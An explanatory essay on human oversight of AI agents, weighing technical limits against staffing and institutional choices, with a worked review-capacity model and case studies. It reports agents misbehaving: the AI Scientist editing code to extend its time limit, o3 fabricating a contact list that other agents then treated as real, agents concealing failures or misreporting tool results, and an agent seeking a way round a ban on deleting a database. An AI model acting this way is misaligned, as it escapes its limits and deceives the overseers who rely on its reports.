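# Human oversight of AI agents: technical limits and institutional choices

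## What it takes for people to oversee AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little or no human direction between the steps. Human oversight of an agent means people monitor it and can correct, stop or reverse what it does. Companies now run agents that write software, answer customers, fill in web forms and update business records. Most rules for such systems call for human oversight in some form, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that AI companies tell users to check the output and that the companies' agents ask for approval along the way.

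People disagree about what limits this supervision. Some think the limits are technical, because agents act too fast, too often and too opaquely for a person to follow, and the software for reviewing their work is not good enough. Others think the quality of oversight depends mainly on what an organisation spends on it, so the main limits are staff, budgets and purchasing decisions. To compare these views, it helps to know what an agent does, where a person can step in, and how much work that takes.

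### From goal to result

An AI agent runs in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning how to make progress, acting with whatever tools are available, observing the outcome, and repeating. A large language model does the planning, in the sense that it outputs text that sets the next step. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns that text into an action, such as running a command or sending an email, and feeds the result back to the model. A developer can also place a checkpoint in the harness, so that an action doesn't go ahead until a person approves it.

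Suppose a user tells an agent to chase overdue invoices. The agent might search a mailbox, query the accounts, draft forty reminders and send them, though the user chose none of those steps. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, Passi and Singh say that the user delegates discretion along with the work. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the "goal-plan-execution gap". The agent can misread the goal when it plans, or depart from the plan when it acts.

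During fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly's speed was close to the average, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The team found the error only when they reviewed the procedure, and the lead researcher described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

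AI agents differ in how much they do without a person involved. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. To be included, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and to change things on a computer, not just read them. The ordinary chat modes of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and wait for the next instruction. Browser agents need much less input once the user has given them a task. Several business-workflow agents start by themselves when an email arrives or a database record changes, with no human involved while the task runs.

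### Where a person can stand

A person *in the loop* must approve an action before it takes effect. The agent shows a permission prompt (a request for approval of one action) and waits. This is the strictest and slowest arrangement, so designers usually reserve it for some actions. Coding agents in the index of Staufer and colleagues request approval before they edit files or run commands, while browser agents tend to request it only at logins and payments.

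Before an agent starts, someone has to decide which actions it may take alone and which need a person's approval. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) describe a specification that lists which tools each agent may use, which actions always need a human decision, and how much the agent may spend. Separate software then intercepts each proposed action and allows it, blocks it, removes part of it, or sends it to a person. In their prototype, a supply-chain scenario averaged about 32 tool calls and 9 human reviews per run, and a research-assistant scenario about 17 calls and 1 review. A script approved everything automatically in these trials, so the counts show how much reviewing such a design requires, but not how well people would do it.

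A person *on the loop* watches while the agent acts, and the agent continues unless that person steps in. Five of the 30 products offered some form of "watch mode" for this. This avoids the delay of waiting for approval, but the person has to notice a problem, understand it and react before the damage is done.

*After-the-fact audit* means reviewing records after the agent has acted. An auditor can take as long as necessary and can restore a deleted file if there is a backup, but cannot unsend an email. The records can also be long. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. To answer this one-sentence question, the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

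Passi and Singh add a fourth kind of work that they call steering, which means setting the agent's instructions, permissions and limits before it runs. People are still needed in the other three positions, and steering determines how much they will have to deal with.

### The four conditions

A person in one of these positions may still be unable to do anything useful. Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention.

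*Knowledge* means the overseer understands what the system can do, where it tends to fail and what correct work looks like. In the biology lab, one recurring danger was that the programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. An agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible, so a reviewer who does not know to check for this error will approve the work.

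*Observation* means seeing enough of what the agent does, in a form that a person can interpret. A complete log shows enough but may be too hard to interpret. Passi and Singh want developers to highlight the few cues that reveal a failure, such as a plot of a walking fly's leg movements, where the left and right legs should visibly alternate.

*Control* means that the overseer can direct and restrict the agent by limiting its tools and data, requiring confirmation, or forbidding a course of action. The limits also have to hold. When the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research, some experiments ran past the team's time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

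*Timely intervention* means being able to pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent before an error compounds. It depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. As Reid and colleagues point out, reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access or roll back its actions. Without that authority, they can approve things but cannot meaningfully interfere.

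In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, developers put most effort into intervention, some into control, and less into knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh attribute this partly to practical difficulty, because it is easier to add a confirmation prompt than to design a usable account of what the agent has done. Their evidence comes from fieldwork and interviews, which are good for showing in detail how oversight fails but can't establish how often it does.

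### Who decides what

No single party can supply all four conditions. The *developer*, the company that builds the model or the agent, decides what the product can show and what it can stop. The model and the agent may come from different companies, since most agents in the index run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These choices reach the customer as safety features. A safety feature is a function of the deployed product, such as an approval gate, log, filter or stop control, that prevents, limits, records or reverses harmful actions.

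Staufer and colleagues found such features unevenly spread. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, ten gave detailed traces of their actions, and nine had documented sandboxing, which confines an agent to a sealed-off environment. Four agents that run autonomously had no documented stop option. The index draws on public documents and correspondence with the companies, so some products may have undocumented features.

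The *buyer* handles procurement, which means choosing products, agreeing contract terms and renewing contracts. A buyer can ask for logs in a usable format, or for the right to an independent assessment after an incident. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations make such rights a condition of adopting an agent, so that access to the records does not depend on the vendor's goodwill after something goes wrong.

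The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the agent and decides how it is supervised. The buyer and deployer are often the same organisation, though a purchasing office may sign the contract and a different department use the agent. The deployer sets the agent's permissions and decides which actions need approval, who reviews them, and how much time and authority the reviewers get. These decisions interact with the developer's. In HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, the developer made approval the default when a customer sets up an action, but the customer can still configure agents that start automatically and work in the background without approval. As Staufer and colleagues remark, neither side fully controls or sees what the other has contributed.

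The *reviewer* comes last and decides the least, choosing only how to spend the available minutes and whether to approve. With many products the reviewer is the user, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that this creates a conflict, because the user wants the task finished but is also supposed to hold it up for review. They recommend that deployers separate the two roles, so that whoever approves the output does not benefit from the approval.

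### How much a given staff can review

The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how these decisions combine. Its two quantities are *coverage*, the share of an agent's consequential actions that a person reviews, and the *catch rate*, the share of reviewed harmful actions that the reviewer stops.

coverage = min(1, (reviewers × usable minutes per hour) ÷ (actions per hour × minutes per review))

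share of harm stopped = coverage × catch rate × share of reviews that finish before the action takes effect

The "min" caps coverage at 100%, however many reviewers there are. The second line treats all harmful actions as equally bad and assumes they are just as likely to reach reviewers as harmless ones.

The first line resembles a constraint in Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which studies patent offices, courts and journals that face a flood of AI-written submissions. Naito argues that real review is possible only while the load, meaning the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs, stays within the reviewers' capacity. Beyond that point, the share of items they can review equals capacity divided by load. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. He also argues that load will eventually outrun capacity, but only for institutions where any outsider may submit. That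 forecast doesn't apply to a company that runs its own agents, because the company can choose how many to run, though the ratio still does.

If a group of agents performs 600 consequential actions an hour and each action needs 2 minutes of review, every hour of agent work requires 1,200 minutes of reviewing. If a reviewer manages 45 usable minutes an hour, full coverage takes 27 reviewers. Three reviewers have 135 minutes between them, enough to cover 11% of the actions. If they catch half of the harmful actions they review, and finish every review in time to stop the action, they stop under 6% of all harmful actions.

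Suppose next that a filter screens the 600 actions and passes on only 60 an hour, including 80% of the harmful ones. Reviewing them takes 120 minutes, which the same three people can manage. Because the filter's selection isn't random, the coverage that matters is the share of harmful actions reviewed, which is 80%. If reviewers catch half of the harmful actions they see, they catch 40% of all harmful actions.

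| Arrangement | Actions per hour | Actions reviewed per hour | Harmful actions reviewed | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 reviewers, no filter | 600 | 600 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 reviewers, no filter | 600 | about 67 | 11% | under 6% |
| 3 reviewers, filter first | 600 | 60 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 reviewers, every action waits for approval | about 67 | about 67 | 100% | 50% |

The filter stops nearly as much harm as 24 extra reviewers would, but only because we assume it finds 80% of the harm. If it found 30%, the same three reviewers would stop 15%. In the last row, which shows the pure in-the-loop arrangement, nothing gets past the reviewers unseen, but the shortage of reviewers slows the agents to about a ninth of their speed.

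Someone can change each of these terms. The deployer largely sets the number of actions by deciding how many agents to run and what they may do. For example, an agent without access to the payment system proposes no payments that need checking. The minutes per review depend on review tooling, which is software that selects, summarises or displays agent activity for human reviewers. The developer may build that tooling, or the buyer may get it elsewhere. The deployer's staffing determines the number of reviewers and their usable minutes. Whether a review finishes in time depends on approval gates, which the developer has to offer and the deployer has to switch on. The catch rate, for which 50% is only a placeholder until someone measures it, depends on the reviewer's skill and attention and on the tools and training that others provide.

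The main reason to distrust the neat results in the table is that the terms are not independent. Three reviewers could claim full coverage of the 600 actions by spending 13.5 seconds on each, but that would beat a careful review of 11% only if the catch rate at 13.5 seconds stayed above about 5.6%, which is uncertain. Naito cites evidence from patent examination, where examiners have fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Promoted examiners search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less often valid. Frequent prompts also cause approval fatigue, in which a person's attention declines as the requests pile up.

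Load also affects how soon reviews begin. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies queueing theory to teams that check AI output. In its model, the wait before a review begins grows with ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. The three reviewers behind the filter use 120 of their 135 minutes, so ρ is 0.89 and the factor is 8. A fourth reviewer would lower the factor to 2. If requests arrive at random and review times vary about as much as their average, the formula gives a mean wait of roughly seven minutes for three reviewers and 80 seconds for four. Three reviewers have enough total time for the work, but if they are on the loop and the agent doesn't wait for them, many of their reviews will come too late.

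Bartolucci and Vivo also show that reviewers who use their time optimally respond to such pressure by approving more low- and medium-risk items without checking them and spending less time on the rest. This result is theoretical, and tired people may do worse. Either way, coverage and catch rate can both fall when the agents are busiest. Reid and colleagues recommend that deployers set a maximum load per reviewer and track how long items wait in the queue, the time spent on each decision and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the deployer should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

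## The case that technical limits come first

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies for the US Department of Transportation, handles about 500,000 inspections a year and expects that it still misses many fraudulent carriers. Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several of the department's units, thinks AI agents could speed up the work by requesting documents from carriers and taking over other low-risk tasks. In May 2026 he told a technology conference that for such uses he saw no option "but for the human to get out of the loop". "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor," he added, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*.

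Saini was talking about throughput. Other people make a stronger claim, that no budget makes case-by-case human review of agents workable. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

- Agents act faster than people can read.
- The volume of activity multiplies with the number of agents.
- Long sequences of actions are opaque, even to a reviewer with time to spare.
- People's attention fades when errors are rare, and so do the skills they need to spot one.
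- Organisations must therefore automate review or limit it to a few decisions.

In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou makes the claim from his own experience of running a company with five to twenty agents working for him at once. Each agent finishes in a couple of minutes and then needs a decision from him, and he writes that "there's no GPU I can buy to fix that". He cites laboratory experiments by the psychologist Harold Pashler, in which the brain did not select a response to a second task until it had finished selecting one for the first. Danjou admits that he is stretching experiments on reflexes to make a point about managing agents. The bigger problem is that this limit applies to one person, and a company can hire more reviewers. Anyone who claims that no budget would be enough has to explain why more reviewers would not help.

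### Speed and gates

In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legal scholars argue that people will struggle to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when agents and their subagents interact. They also argue that the usual emergency tools, such as kill switches and rollbacks, may be useless once an agent has done something irreversible. Reid and colleagues add that a failure can spread through a group of agents before anyone can step in.

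However, an agent's speed is a problem for the reviewer only if its actions take effect without approval. If a payment has to wait for approval, it doesn't matter that the agent drafted it in two seconds. The usual objection is that waiting defeats the purpose of having an agent. The legal scholars themselves note that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the main selling point of agents, that they work on their own. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, although Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, points out that such a count includes a person going home for the night as a bottleneck.

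These drawbacks are reasons not to want a gate, but they don't show that a reviewer can't do the job. The argument from speed is much stronger where waiting itself does damage. *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, describes a fleet of agents that does routine security work "at a machine pace" while people oversee it. An intruder won't stop while the defender's agent waits for approval, so a gate could be worse than no gate here.

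### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues call it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow. Adding agents makes it worse, because each one takes its own actions and also sends messages to the others. If every agent can message every other, 5 agents have 10 possible channels between them and 20 agents have 190.

On their account, saturated reviewers keep approving requests, but their approvals come to mean less. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, leads them to stop forming their own views. Repeated requests then wear down their scrutiny until approval becomes a reflex. This can go on for a long time before any harmful action gets through, and the records look fine in the meantime because a person has approved every item. Saturation may therefore be harder for a manager to notice than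 a growing backlog.

This is probably the most useful idea on the technical side, but it doesn't establish that review is hopeless. Reid and colleagues treat saturation as a failure that the deploying organisation can prevent. Automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions, leaving people to review those that are novel, irreversible or high in impact. The multiplication is also partly a forecast. From talks with insurers, online marketplaces, start-ups and other companies, the same researchers found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose. Customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel.

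Suppose that each of the 500,000 inspections Saini cites led to one agent decision, and that a person needed ten minutes to review it. The reviews would take about 83,000 hours a year, or the working time of 52 people at 1,600 hours each. A government department can employ 52 people. If the agency wanted its agents to check each of the roughly 7 million drivers once a year, the same review would take about 730 people, or 7,300 if each check involved ten decisions. The ten minutes and the number of decisions are guesses, but they illustrate how reviewers can be the "limiting factor". The agency can expand its checks only as far as it is willing to pay for reviewers, and the cost would become unreasonable somewhere between 52 and 7,300 of them.

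### Records that don't explain themselves

Adding reviewers helps less if none of them can tell what happened. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight illegibility" for cases where every action may be readable in a log but the planning behind it is scattered across the contexts of several agents. A model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a task, offers some help but doesn't always match what the model then does. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents sometimes invent tools, misreport what a tool returned, or write reports that conceal a failure. A reviewer may be unable to answer even a basic question, such as why the agent changed its plan.

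A public experiment called the AI Village shows how such a record can go wrong. In mid-2025, four agents from several companies were organising an event together when one of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real, and the four agents spent four days searching for the list. Someone who opened the logs on the third day would have seen the agents taking sensible-looking steps to find a document that appeared in the shared folder.

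In this case, though, people did notice, and they told the agents several times that the list did not exist. The agents carried on, and the overseers had no effective way to correct the problem short of ending the search. Reid and colleagues suggest that a tag on each file recording who made it, and on what evidence, would have exposed the empty one, though they don't claim that this or any other measure is a clean fix.

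*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* accepts that speed and complexity undermine direct review but argues that people can oversee AI without understanding every internal computation. To check a refund, a clerk needs the receipt, the amount and the refund policy, but not the agent's reasoning. Checking only the result works when it is easy to verify without the process, but it failed for the fruit flies, where a wrong method gave an acceptable number. Opacity is therefore a serious limit on oversight of research, legal work and long-range planning, but much less of a limit for refunds.

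### Fading attention

Psychologists knew about the problem of attention long before AI agents existed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, drawing on vigilance studies going back to 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens (quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation*, 2020). She concluded that people cannot do the basic job of watching for unlikely abnormalities, so a machine has to do it. For agents, this is mainly an argument against putting a person on the loop, where they watch a screen on which things nearly always go well.

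A person in the loop has many actions to review and gets tired of reviewing them. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told Lyons that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions will do a good job, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to emergency department nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but to fewer after weeks of false ones.

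*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions to send to a person for approval. One sends five actions, and the reviewer reads each carefully. The other sends hundreds, and by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit, so a malicious action late in the stream gets through. In an invented example, the first guard sends 70% of harmful actions to the reviewer, who catches 90% of those, so together they stop 63%. A guard that sends every action does better only if its tired reviewer still catches more than 63%. This is a good argument for asking the reviewer less often, but it doesn't support never asking.

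Employers can also help reviewers stay attentive. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to watching a source on which little happens, and a deployer can make more happen by planting known errors for reviewers to find. It can also shorten shifts or rotate people. Brandwine complains that humans "are not terribly consistent", but *The ironies of human factors* (2025) defends variability in human performance as an asset that most of the usual remedies for human error depend on. A reviewer who always behaved the same way would be more predictable, but might also approve an unusual case that deserved a second look.

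Amazon's own conduct complicates Brandwine's position. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that after a series of outages in early 2026, the company began requiring a senior engineer's sign-off on all AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level staff. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon maintained that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed bad advice which an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The sign-off rule is compatible with Brandwine's position, because code changes arrive more slowly than an agent's individual commands and Brandwine allows for human approval where a company absolutely needs it.

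### The ironies of automation

The most troubling argument on this side is that overseeing an automated system erodes the abilities that oversight requires. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial plants, argues that automation may expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, diagnosing the failure requires knowledge of the process, and both decay without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. After years of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner when they have to take over.

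Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents take over the work, reviewers get less practice at it and rely more on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, have treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, or assumed that code is correct because it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't claim that anyone has observed it. If a developer counts approvals as successes when training the next model, tired reviewers will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which will make the next round of review worse.

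*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the worry to people who never acquire the skill. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that gives this work to agents also stops training its future reviewers. This argument comes closest of those here to showing that money can't solve the problem, because a company can't quickly hire experts nobody has trained. But it comes from an economic model, and the shortage would take years to develop.

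How fast reviewers of agents lose their skills is uncertain. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from older automation, chatbot users and programmers' accounts of their own boredom. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while a plan is already under way. This difference explains why reviewing an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't get better at it.

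Mitchell and colleagues support only part of the technical view. They want developers to change the product, for instance by having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, or by grouping related actions into one batch. They also want deployers to change the organisation, with enforced breaks, rotation, and regular practice at the underlying task without AI. They partly agree that better tools will solve the problem, but say that no interface can cure the fatigue of an overlong session. Employers pay for the hours spent on breaks and practice, so if these remedies work, spending more money does improve oversight.

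### Leaving the loop or rebuilding it

People who accept most of these premises still disagree about what to do. Some want people out of the loop, though usually only for some decisions. Saini would hand over "benign decisions" but says the government must be able to explain the others. At the same conference, Melody Bell of the Department of Energy promised that her office would "never take the human being out of the equation". The two officials may not be far apart, since Saini's proposal would still keep people involved in some decisions.

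Amazon's alternative to constant approval relies on permissions. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* describes fixed rules against destructive actions, a ceiling on what each agent may do, and narrower permissions that the system generates for each task. Every agent has its own identity in the logs, and whoever deployed it is accountable for what it does. People still write the rules, but they steer agents instead of approving their actions. Brandwine acknowledges a weakness in this approach: an agent told it may not delete a database will look for another way to reach the same goal. Telling the agent why the action is off limits has worked better. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose a similar approach but involve people more. An agent can ask for help when it is uncertain, and the software that coordinates the agents can call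 for review when costs or behaviour look unusual.

Others expect better tools to restore the human role. *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See*, an opinion article on Mondaq, argues that the most advanced agents already exceed what people can oversee and that only another machine can decode what they do. Its author is encouraged by factory safety systems, which turn machine activity that people can't understand into warnings they can act on, but complains that AI companies released the agents before the controls. Catalini and colleagues also want heavy investment in tools that make agents' work easier to check, because they expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time.

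Reid and colleagues also warn against having AI check AI, since two models can make the same mistakes. They cite a study of over 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An automated reviewer (a model or classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of a person) may therefore miss the errors that the agent is prone to make. Using a different model as the reviewer helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

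The consultant Jason Bloomberg, in SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), considers both approaches insufficient. He thinks tighter permissions, better tools and more powerful reviewers are all worth having, but that human-in-the-loop governance will still fail once a company tries to scale it. Many of the flaws he lists are psychological or technical. However, his reasons for expecting the remedies to fall short are predictions about what managers will choose. He predicts that the business will want more powerful agents, faster work and a smaller headcount, and that "the business will win" in a conflict with the people responsible for governance.

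## The case that institutions choose how much oversight they get

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". Saini had reached much the same conclusion because people are slow, but Rojas blamed cutbacks that had left his department short of staff and contract support. "We just don't have the resources anymore," Rojas said, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

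If he is right about his department, it lacks reviewers because of budget decisions that could have been made differently. On the institutional view, most failures of oversight are like this. The deployer decides how many agents run, what they are allowed to access, who reviews them, and whether reviewing is a job or something done between other duties. Reviewers lack time, training and power because no one paid for them. When an agent then does damage, the reviewer tends to get the blame, so the people who set the budget have little reason to change it.

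The FedScoop opinion article *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that a government agency can satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement on paper with a reviewer who lacks the information, expertise, time or backing to challenge the system. Its proposed remedy starts well before any review, with purchasing standards and a named official who can suspend the system.

### Running agents without a reviewer

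Rojas would give each agent "minimal privileges, minimal role", and he would not let it inherit his own access rights. He would let agents run without a person only in an agency that manages risk well, has analysed its networks and has a good "demilitarized zone", a buffer network between internal systems and the outside. He says his department qualifies. It also follows the "zero trust" approach to security, in which every user and program has to prove its right to each resource, and he expects this to help staff monitor the agents continuously.

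In a webinar on 2 November, according to MeriTalk's *USDA Official*, he said he would keep a person in the loop for "some very important things" and restrict the other agents tightly enough that they wouldn't need one. Administrators could put time limits on an agent's permissions, and renew, reduce or withdraw them depending on how it behaved. In effect, he would put less effort into approving actions and more into steering and monitoring agents.

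Steering and monitoring also need staff, since someone has to define the roles, read the alerts and repeat the risk assessments. In the same webinar, Rojas described an intrusion the week before into databases behind some of the department's websites. He had struggled to find the right people to contact because some colleagues he used to work with had left or been affected by the cuts. MeriTalk's account does not link the intrusion to an AI agent. But a misbehaving agent would require the same kind of response, and a department that has lost the people who know its databases will be slow to respond.

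Other officials with tight budgets have made different choices. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said at the October conference that a human "has always to be in the loop". At the State Department, Ray Romano of the Cyber Threat and Investigations division said in May that "nobody's hiring thousands more people to do this work". FedScoop's *State Department is testing agentic AI to ‘buy back time’ for workers* describes his test of an agent that sorts through the malware on a thumb drive in 25 minutes, a job that takes a person four days. Before giving the agent to staff, his team is measuring its error rate and comparing its output with analyses that people have already done. Using existing analyses makes the comparison easy, but if people stop doing them, the team will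 eventually run out of new ones to compare with.

The officials made these remarks at conferences, and none said how many agent actions people review or how many bad ones they stop, so the three agencies may differ less in practice than the remarks suggest. It is also somewhat unclear who is choosing. Rojas can decide what an agent may access, but he can't reverse the cuts. The shortage is a choice only for the people who set his department's budget, while he has to take it as given, just as he does the speed of the software.

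### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the image to accidents with automated systems, where blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation. The operator had only limited control over what happened, while the designers and managers who had more control go unnoticed.

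One of Elish's cases involves a role similar to overseeing an agent. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo whose own safety features would probably have braked in time, but Uber's autonomous mode disabled them. The driver was looking down, perhaps at the touchscreen for monitoring the car or at her phone. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Without claiming that the driver did her job well, Elish asks whether anyone should have been given that job, when researchers had long known that people are bad at taking over from automation at the last moment.

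The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 followed the same pattern. Early headlines blamed human error, and operators did make the accident worse by shutting off backup pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the gauge operators relied on misled them. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters and told workers to cut corners on valve tests to save money.

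In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer took the blame rather than the technicians. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the story reached the public only after months of inquiries had found a software error. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely right after a highly publicised accident, when an operator seems to have had a chance to act.

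Her article is about how the press and the public assign blame, mainly in the United States, and she leaves legal liability aside. A few well-chosen accidents can't show how common the pattern is, and they don't show that better-resourced operators would have prevented the harm. In another of her cases, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to carry out a basic recovery. All 228 people on board died. The manufacturer knew about the sensor problem but had not yet replaced the parts on that aircraft, which supports the institutional view. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, which fits Bainbridge's argument about lost skills.

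Passi and Singh see the same arrangement developing with AI agents. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and users could interrupt it. A recorded permission prompt makes it easy to blame the user who clicked "approve", whether or not the prompt gave them enough information to refuse.

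### What deployers would have to provide

Passi and Singh make three recommendations to deployers so that users don't take the blame for other people's decisions. One is that, besides securing access to the vendor's records, a deployer should define in advance what counts as an incident, how staff report it, and who can demand disclosure or an independent review. The definition should include failures of integrity as well as security breaches, so a result that an agent reached by the wrong method, as in the fruit-fly analysis, would count even if no data leaked.

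They also argue that an organisation that names a person responsible for oversight needs to pay for the time, training and colleagues that person requires. It should specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order it to repeat a task or contest its output before anyone relies on it. Review should be a recognised part of someone's workload. In specialised fields, the deployer also has to work out what expertise the reviewer needs, because a manager with full authority to stop a biology agent may not know when to stop it.

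They also want oversight at several levels. A user needs usable controls, a team needs a way to escalate problems, and the organisation needs audits and records that outlast any one project. Otherwise an agent that one employee adopted as an experiment can end up connected to shared databases while that employee is still the only person watching it.

This would add friction to a product that companies market as easy to use, as Passi and Singh openly acknowledge. They don't estimate the cost. They also didn't compare organisations that follow the advice with those that don't, so it remains a reasonable inference from fieldwork.

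### Six German agencies

In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether public bodies are equipped to oversee agents. They used the technical literature to derive five tasks that come with deploying an agent: coordinating the departments involved, keeping the agent's activity visible, testing it before use, securing it and auditing it. Drawing on the public administration literature, they hypothesised that bureaucracies would have trouble with a system that crosses departmental lines and continuously produces things to check, because they split work among specialised units that deal with each other through formal approvals.

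They then interviewed one official from each of six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal). Data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility each had dedicated people or units with considerable authority, including the right to veto a project. Only one official described a comparable body for AI. In general, the agencies had well-established governance only where a law required it.

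Even the strong units got involved only when a project started, took in a new kind of data or moved to a new stage, and nobody treated governance as continuous once a project had been approved. Several officials described the relationship with compliance staff as adversarial, and some teams trimmed their projects before those staff could see them. Outside the digital units, employees had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and they saw supervising an imperfect tool as another burden.

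Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents would aggravate three problems that these agencies already have:

- Oversight has to be continuous, but consultation between project teams and compliance units is already too expensive, and agents would multiply the occasions for it. Responsibility therefore has to move towards the departments that use the agents.
- Those departments need new skills, because keeping track of an agent and evaluating its work takes knowledge of both the subject and the technology. Specialist units can still run tests before deployment and occasional audits.
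- Departments have to coordinate, since agents reach into tools and databases that belong to different parts of the organisation, and someone has to settle who answers for what.

The first conclusion is in tension with the interviews because it would mean more oversight work for the same employees who already feel overloaded. It can work only if managers relieve them of other duties or hire more people. Schmitz and colleagues also want to keep some central oversight, partly because working with an agent may influence the judgement of the people who oversee it.

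Six interviews are thin evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. All six officials came from an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, and they were mostly describing the oversight of ordinary digital projects; the researchers themselves extended the findings to agents. Still, the same agencies that had almost no authority over AI had given a data protection officer a veto. A veto over a project is much easier to arrange than supervision of a running agent, but it suggests that an agency can establish the authority when it has to.

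### Rules that require a human

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that laws requiring human oversight of AI can make things worse, even if agencies build oversight where the law demands it. Of the 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and court or agency policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 require that a human keep discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

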